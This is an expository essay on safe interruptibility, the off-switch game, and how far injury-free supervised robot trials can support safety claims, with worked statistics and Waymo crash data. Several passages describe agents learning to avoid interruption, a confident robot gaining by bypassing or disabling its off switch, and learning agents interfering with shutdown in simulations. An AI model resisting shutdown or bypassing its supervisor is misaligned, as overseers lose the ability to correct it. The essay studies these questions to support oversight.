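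"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible when interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. The paper treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of the world the agent is learning about.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Two classic rules update Q, the estimate of future reward, using different targets:

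- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × the Q of the action that the robot actually took next

Suppose the best action outside is worth 10 and a forced stop is worth 0. Ignoring *r* and γ, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 10, whether or not somebody stops the robot there. If supervisors stop it half the time, Sarsa assigns going outside a value of 5, so the robot would choose an indoor job worth 6 instead. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also fixed Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

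#### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. It also assumes that the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often. That is acceptable in a mathematical model, but a robot near people should never try certain actions.

Constant interruption would prevent this exploration, so the proof requires the robot to ignore some presses of the button. In one schedule that works, a press at step *t* takes effect with probability 1 − *c*/log(*t*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, or roughly 28 hours at ten steps a second. A smaller *c* reduces this share, but an emergency stop has to work on every press.

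HIL-SERL's update resembles the repaired Sarsa because its target uses the action the policy would choose next. But HIL-SERL uses neural networks and continuous movements, which the proof doesn't cover.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later extended the theory to several agents learning at once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) linked safe interruptibility to off-policy methods, which can learn the value of one behaviour while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method is off-policy doesn't reliably predict whether it ignores interventions. The quantity the method optimizes matters more, and methods that search directly for the highest total reward do take interventions into account.

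Safe interruptibility also conflicts with using stops to teach safety. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly. If the reward counts only cups delivered, a robot that learns nothing from being stopped may keep reaching past somebody's face. If each stop brings a penalty, the robot may learn to avoid whatever makes the supervisor press the switch, which isn't always the danger. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having reviewers penalize the dangerous movement, whether or not anyone stopped it.

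### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that calculates the consequences of its actions would have a reason to let someone switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0:

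| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect supervisor | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a supervisor who catches 70% of bad cases | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 | 3.6 |

A robot benefits from deferring to its supervisor because the supervisor knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which chance sets the action's value and only the person learns it.

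False alarms can make deferring worse than acting at once, but missed dangers alone never do, because the supervisor still prevents some of the bad outcomes. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the supervisor catches 70% of bad cases but also blocks 10% of good ones, deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 20 = 8.25. The robot now does slightly better by its own calculation if it bypasses the supervisor, but the person needs the off switch most when the robot's confidence is mistaken.

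Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They don't recommend making robots as uncertain as possible, because one that is too uncertain would be ineffective. They acknowledge that in their model, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. With other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

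The model of human error also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, but in a real trial, a supervisor who is looking at another robot can miss a disastrous movement as easily as a trivial one. The robot in the game waits for permission, whereas in most supervised trials the robot keeps moving unless someone stops it. A supervisor who hasn't noticed the danger therefore has the same effect as one who approves.

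### Power cuts and stop requests

The off-switch game is about a robot that can choose whether to accept a stop. The policies in HG-DAgger, Sirius and HIL-SERL don't make this choice, and a hardware power cut doesn't depend on it.

A stop request, such as the key press in *HELP* or the spoken "stop" in *HATS*, works only if software receives it and acts on it. A crashed program or a lost connection can make the request fail even when the robot has no incentive to resist. But Langlois and Everitt found that, in small simulated worlds, some learning methods produced agents that interfered with being switched off.

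A laboratory can reduce both risks by keeping the learned policy out of the path between the button and the motors. A walking humanoid's fallback controller has to stay in that path, but it can run separately so the learned policy can't delay or override it.

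## From a trial without injuries to a claim of safety

A laboratory that finishes a supervised trial without an injury may want to conclude that its robot is safe. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. Nobody suffered an injury during the trial.
2. The laboratory would have noticed an injury.
3. The trial was long enough.
4. The conditions of the trial match those of later use.
5. The robot and its software stay the same.
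6. The supervisor will stay, or the laboratory knows how much harm the supervisor prevented.

### Whether anyone got hurt

A paper that doesn't mention injuries has not reported that there were none. Ahn and colleagues, for example, do not report an injury count for AutoRT.

People also overlook injuries or keep quiet about them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that official American figures miss 25% of road injuries and 60% of crashes. If a laboratory likewise hears of only three injuries in four, the highest injury rate compatible with its clean log is a third higher than it would be if every injury were reported.

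A laboratory can find out about injuries more easily than a road authority can, though, because it has few people to ask and often has video of each episode. A broken wrist is hard to miss, but bruises and strained backs are more likely to go unreported, especially if people expect a report to stop the project.

The amount of detail in the log matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. The software can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log records failures but not which kind they were, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

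### What an uneventful trial can prove

Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per episode that the robot would harm someone if nobody stopped it. Let *q* be the share of those harms that the supervisor prevents. During the trial, people come to harm at the rate:

*p* = *h*(1 − *q*)

If the episodes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a trial, we set this chance to 5%:

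(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of trials of that length would have at least one injury. Dividing by 1 − *q* gives the matching upper bound for the robot alone, 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies these formulas to imaginary injury-free trials. Two of the trial sizes come from AutoRT, which ran about 77,000 episodes in total, including 936 with its learned policy.

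| Episodes without an injury | Bound on *h*(1 − *q*) | Bound on *h* if *q* = 0.9 | Bound on *h* if *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 936 | 1 in 312 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 3 |
| 77,000 | 1 in 25,700 | 1 in 2,570 | 1 in 257 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 33,300 | 1 in 3,330 |

A better supervisor makes a trial without injuries less informative about the robot alone. With a perfect supervisor, no trial would end in injury, however dangerous the robot was. A laboratory that wants a cautious estimate of *h* should therefore assume that its supervisors were excellent, because assuming that they were mediocre would make the robot look safer.

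Even a rate within the bound on *h*(1 − *q*) could mean a lot of harm. After 77,000 clean episodes, the laboratory can't rule out a rate that would cause an average of three injuries in the next 77,000. Without the supervisor, the average could be 30 if *q* was 0.9, or 300 if it was 0.99. A single injury in 77,000 episodes would raise the bound less than readers may expect, from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 16,200.

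The value of *q* depends on both the supervisor and the robot. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, make this point about automatic safety monitors, whose effectiveness nobody can estimate separately from the vehicle they protect, and it applies to human supervisors too. Suppose a robot makes ten dangerous movements in 10,000 episodes, nine slow and one fast, and the supervisor stops all the slow ones but never the fast one. Then *q* is 0.9. If engineers eliminate the slow movements, the robot makes one-tenth as many dangerous movements, but *q* falls to 0 and the people around the robot are as likely to get hurt as before.

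### Repeated scenes and shared causes

The 3/*n* rule treats every episode as an independent test. A robot that picks up the same sponge from the same table 100 times provides much less evidence than 100 independent tests would. AutoRT's 77,000 episodes used just over 6,650 different instructions. If every repeat of an instruction were certain to have the same outcome as the first attempt, *n* would fall to about 6,650, and the bound on *h*(1 − *q*) would weaken to about 1 in 2,200.

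Episodes with the same instruction could still differ, because the surroundings could change. AutoRT used more than 100 objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, with a different selection scattered around the rooms each day. But about 95% of the episodes came from a single scripted picking routine.

A fleet also provides less independent evidence if all its robots run the same policy, because they have the same blind spots. If the policy fails to recognize people in dark clothing, a hundred robots in a room where everyone wears white will reveal no more about this failure than one robot would.

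Bishop and colleagues reply that treating trips or miles as independent is a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. Salako and Muhammad are more wary of assuming independence when the software makes many decisions in quick succession, and call the assumption approximate at best.

Doubt about independence can have a surprising effect. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who has such doubts can eventually lose confidence as failure-free tests accumulate. A likely reason is that a very long run of identical results begins to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. This can't happen if the assessor thinks the software may be entirely free of faults. Cautious confidence then rises towards a ceiling:

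θ/(θ + (1 − *b*)φ)

Here θ is the prior probability that the software has no faults, *b* is the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out, and φ measures part of the doubt about independence. If θ is 0.5, φ is 0.1 and *b* is tiny, the ceiling is about 83%, no matter how long the testing continues.

### When the surroundings or the software change

A trial provides evidence about the conditions under which it ran. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and note that a single test car can't sample every region where a future fleet will drive. Salako and Muhammad count evidence only within a narrow set of conditions, such as one software version at traffic lights in a city, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second. For a robot, the set might be one version of the policy, in kitchens, at one speed limit, with people within reach. Few laboratories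 would have many thousands of episodes for each set of conditions.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports predictions that humanoids will work outside protective cages within 18 months. Erikk Cass of iMerit contrasts a controlled factory with a home full of children, pets, clutter and changing light. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has a commercial interest in robots needing more data, but the contrast is fair.

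The mismatch is worse when staff remove hazards beforehand. AutoRT's episodes, for example, provide no evidence of what the robots would do with a knife on the counter. Suppose 1% of later episodes include such an object and the robot hurts someone in one in 100 of those. These injuries alone would average one per 10,000 episodes, more than double the bound of 1 in 25,700. The trial is better evidence for a warehouse that still bans the same objects than for a household that can't ban them.

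Software updates divide the evidence between versions. If a laboratory spread 77,000 episodes evenly over 30 weeks and updated the policy weekly, the final version would have run for only about 2,570 episodes, and its bound on *h*(1 − *q*) from those episodes would be about 1 in 860. If a system keeps learning during the trial, no single value of *h* applies to the whole period.

Evidence from before a change is still useful if the laboratory can show that the change made the robot no worse. Bishop and colleagues point out that assessors could then treat earlier safe operation as if it came from the latest version, and any resulting error would be on the pessimistic side. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates the effect for a car that moves to a new setting. In its example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the car meets a strict safety goal and 90% confident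 that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence that the car meets the goal is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, where it levels off. Evidence from the new setting increases confidence much more, but it also has diminishing returns.

### Rare and severe harm

A trial can be long enough to reveal bruises and still far too short to reveal deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to match or beat human drivers, using American figures for 2013 and 95% confidence:

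| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

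The figure of 275 million miles is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles that would give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%.

These distances are for cars without a human ready to intervene. If test drivers prevented 90% of the deaths that the software would otherwise cause, it would take 2.75 billion miles without a death to show the same thing about the software alone.

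A similar calculation applies to robots. To show that its robots, left alone, would seriously injure someone less than once in 10 million episodes, a laboratory needs 30 million episodes without such an injury. The fleet of 96 AgiBot robots, which recorded about 24 episodes a minute for nearly seven hours a day, would need about 12 years of 250 working days to record that many. If supervisors prevented 90% of serious injuries, the laboratory would need ten times as many episodes, which would take about 120 years.

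Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. They recommend adding simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot studies, and they want regulations that change as evidence comes in. They accept that some uncertainty will remain.

The main objection to their calculation is that it leaves out everything engineers knew before the car reached the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks it using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

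That is a large saving, but much of it comes from the prior confidence. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that this approach is more realistic because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on what the assessor could already claim.

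### Safe enough for a trial

Defenders of supervised trials can accept all of this and reply that a trial only had to be safe enough as a trial, not prove the robot safe by itself. While the supervisor stays, the rate that matters to the people in the room is *h*(1 − *q*). The 3/*n* bound applies directly to this rate, so the laboratory doesn't need to know *q*.

Ruling out severe injuries may not require billions of episodes either. If an arm is too light and slow to break a bone, whatever the policy does, engineers can establish this by measuring its force and speed. Force limits, barriers and the removal of sharp objects then reduce the remaining risks. This reasoning is sound and follows the order of protective measures in the machinery standards, with the supervisor as a backup.

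Robot developers don't always claim that their robots would be safe on their own. Ahn and colleagues, for example, consider some human supervision necessary.

Bishop and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much a modest claim can rest on. Instead of asking whether a system is safe forever, they ask how likely it is to get through a limited period without an accident. Let *P* be the assessor's prior confidence that the system can't cause an accident at all. If it has run for some time without one, the chance that it will also get through a further period *k* times as long is at least the smallest value of:

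(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *u*^(1 + *k*))/(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *u*)

Here *u* is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period without an accident. If *u* is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have had an accident already. If *u* is close to 1, accidents are so rare that the next period will probably pass without one too. The method assumes the worst case, which lies between these extremes.

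| Length of the next period | Prior confidence needed to be 90% sure of no accident | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the first | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Same as the first | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times the first | 84% | 92% | 98% |

If an assessor starts out 82% confident that a light, slow, fenced robot can't injure anyone, and a trial then causes no injuries, the assessor can be 95% confident that a second trial of the same length will cause none either. Without such confidence at the start, even a long trial without injuries supports a much weaker claim. This initial confidence must come mainly from the robot's physical limits, because nobody can reasonably believe that a human supervisor never misses anything.

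The defence is weaker when the robot is heavy or fast, because the supervisor then has to prevent serious injuries as well as bruises. It also assumes that *q* stays constant, but supervisors tend to relax as the robot improves. It justifies only more trials of the same kind, so a company can't use it to argue that a trial without injuries is a reason to sell the robot for homes.

### Ways to justify removing the supervisor

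Four methods can help a laboratory decide whether the robot can work without a supervisor. They differ in what they measure and in who bears the risk during the evaluation.

| Method | What it reveals | Does anyone face the robot unsupervised during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | How often harm occurs as supervision decreases | Yes, at first only a few people |
| Planted faults | The share of dangers that the supervisor catches | No |
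| Independent safeguards | Whether automatic protection can replace the supervisor | Not if the supervisor stays during testing |
| Written safety case | Gaps in the overall argument | No |

#### Staged release

In a staged release, the laboratory reduces supervision or expands the fleet a little at a time, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. A supervisor might first move from the robot's side to a desk across the room, then watch several robots by camera, and finally respond only to alarms.

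Bishop and colleagues defend expanding a fleet in this way and show how fast it can grow. With 92% prior confidence, one accident-free year justifies 95% confidence that the next five years will also be accident-free, if the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, each later year contains more driving, and this horizon falls from *k* years to √(*k* + 1) − 1 years, or from five years to about 1.45. In another example, quadrupling production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 to 4.5 years. A company can avoid such a drop by increasing production in smaller steps.

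Their formulas assume that neither the system nor its use changes, but removing the supervisor changes the system. Suppose a laboratory has 77,000 clean episodes and will accept a 5% chance of an injury in its first unsupervised stage. The *h*(1 − *q*) calculation limits that stage to about 130 episodes if *q* was 0.9, because *h* could then be as high as 1 in 2,570. If *q* was 0.99, the limit is 13. The laboratory could justify more episodes with prior knowledge about the robot, but not with the clean trial alone.

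With the method Bishop and colleagues use, a single accident also wipes out all the confidence built up so far. They think this is appropriate early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car that should have one every 100 million kilometres.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing safety-critical systems, argues that using accident-free tests alone to justify further tests exposes other road users to undue risk, even when developers believe the system is probably perfect. Releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. The talk proposes expanding operation based on the safety case instead. The people who meet the robot in the earliest stage bear a risk that nobody has measured yet, so the objection is strongest where they haven't agreed to take part.

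#### Planted faults

Planting faults is a way to measure *q* without exposing anyone to an unsupervised robot. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a comparable test of an automatic safety barrier, which has to disengage a machine-learning system when its perception goes wrong. In one numerical example, at least eight successes in ten attempts would validate the barrier's performance. But ten attempts are few, and a barrier that worked only half the time would pass about one such test in 18. The paper also includes a case in which the estimated risk exceeds its target although nobody has observed any harm, which is a good reason to test safeguards directly.

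Suppose a supervisor catches 90 of 100 planted faults. The estimate of *q* is 0.9, but with 95% confidence *q* could be as high as about 0.945. Combined with 77,000 clean episodes, that upper value puts *h* below about 1 in 1,400, with an overall confidence of only about 90% because both figures are uncertain.

If the supervisor catches all 100 faults, that is reassuring as long as the supervisor is staying, but it does not help the laboratory estimate *h* from a clean trial. *q* could be 1, in which case the absence of injuries places no limit on *h*. The laboratory would have to estimate *h* from the stops, using simulation or review to work out which ones prevented harm.

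#### Independent safeguards

An automatic safeguard that keeps working after the supervisor leaves is part of the robot's own safety. How much it adds to the protection the supervisor provides depends on whether the two miss the same dangers, as with a second person in a test car. A force limit and a human observer probably miss only some of the same dangers, since the limit responds to contact and the observer tries to prevent it.

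While the supervisor is still there, a laboratory can test whether a safeguard is ready to take over. For each needed stop, engineers check whether the safeguard acted first or would have acted in time. If the supervisor made 50 needed stops and the safeguard would have made only 30 of them in time, the safeguard isn't ready.

Bishop and colleagues think some safeguards could be simple enough to deserve high confidence, such as a sensor that brakes a vehicle in a mine when it approaches a fixed obstacle too fast. They don't expect this for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations are more complicated. A fenced-in robot that loses power when the gate opens resembles the vehicle in the mine, while a humanoid helping in a kitchen is more like the car.

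#### A written safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Salako and Muhammad explain that the standard ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for assessing the evidence behind such claims for autonomous products, and that ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance for safety-related AI in road vehicles. The Assurance 2.0 approach also involves identifying "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false.

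For a supervised trial, each of the six premises would become a claim with its own evidence. For example, the claim "the conditions match later use" might have the defeater "staff removed all knives", and the laboratory would have to answer it or restrict where the robot can work. Writing down the claims and evidence makes a missing step harder to overlook, though it does not make the robot safer.

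A careful safety case can still be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose assessments failed badly. In a 2022 paper, they add that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. A safety case therefore needs updating as evidence from use arrives, usually through a staged release. A sensible order would be to measure *q* with planted faults, show that automatic safeguards catch what the supervisor catches, write down the argument, and only then begin to withdraw the supervisor.

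### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's cars now provide a kind of evidence that a supervised trial can't. Nobody sits in them ready to brake or steer, so *q* is 0 for an on-board supervisor, and the crashes reflect what the cars do without one. Because there have been crashes, researchers can compare crash rates instead of relying on an upper bound calculated from zero events.

Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes the average crash rate of human drivers in the areas where it operates, calculates how many crashes they would have had over the same distance, and compares this with its own number. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The published differences also imply roughly how many crashes there were:

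| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected | Implied expected number | Implied actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,030 | about 185 |
| Airbag going off in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, so chance affects it more than the result for all injuries, which is based on many more. If the human benchmark is exact, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement.

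The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside American research group, found a similar result when it analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered crashes in four cities from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. In one of those cities, Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, which shows that an average over several cities can hide a place where the cars do worse.

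The record has other limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The human benchmark is an estimate, and Waymo describes it as a benchmark for surface streets, so it is of little use for judging motorway driving. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but their figure applies only if nobody dies over that distance. At the human rate they used, one would expect about three deaths.

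This evidence also came after Waymo had removed the supervisors. Even with no injuries in its first 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix, Waymo could only have shown a rate below one injury per 22,000 miles, which is about 60 times the reported human rate. It had to base the decision to remove supervisors on other grounds, including supervised driving and counterfactual simulation. A company that wants to leave a robot alone with people for the first time also has no evidence from unsupervised operation. Waymo's later success with cars can't replace that evidence, because it concerns a different machine in different surroundings.
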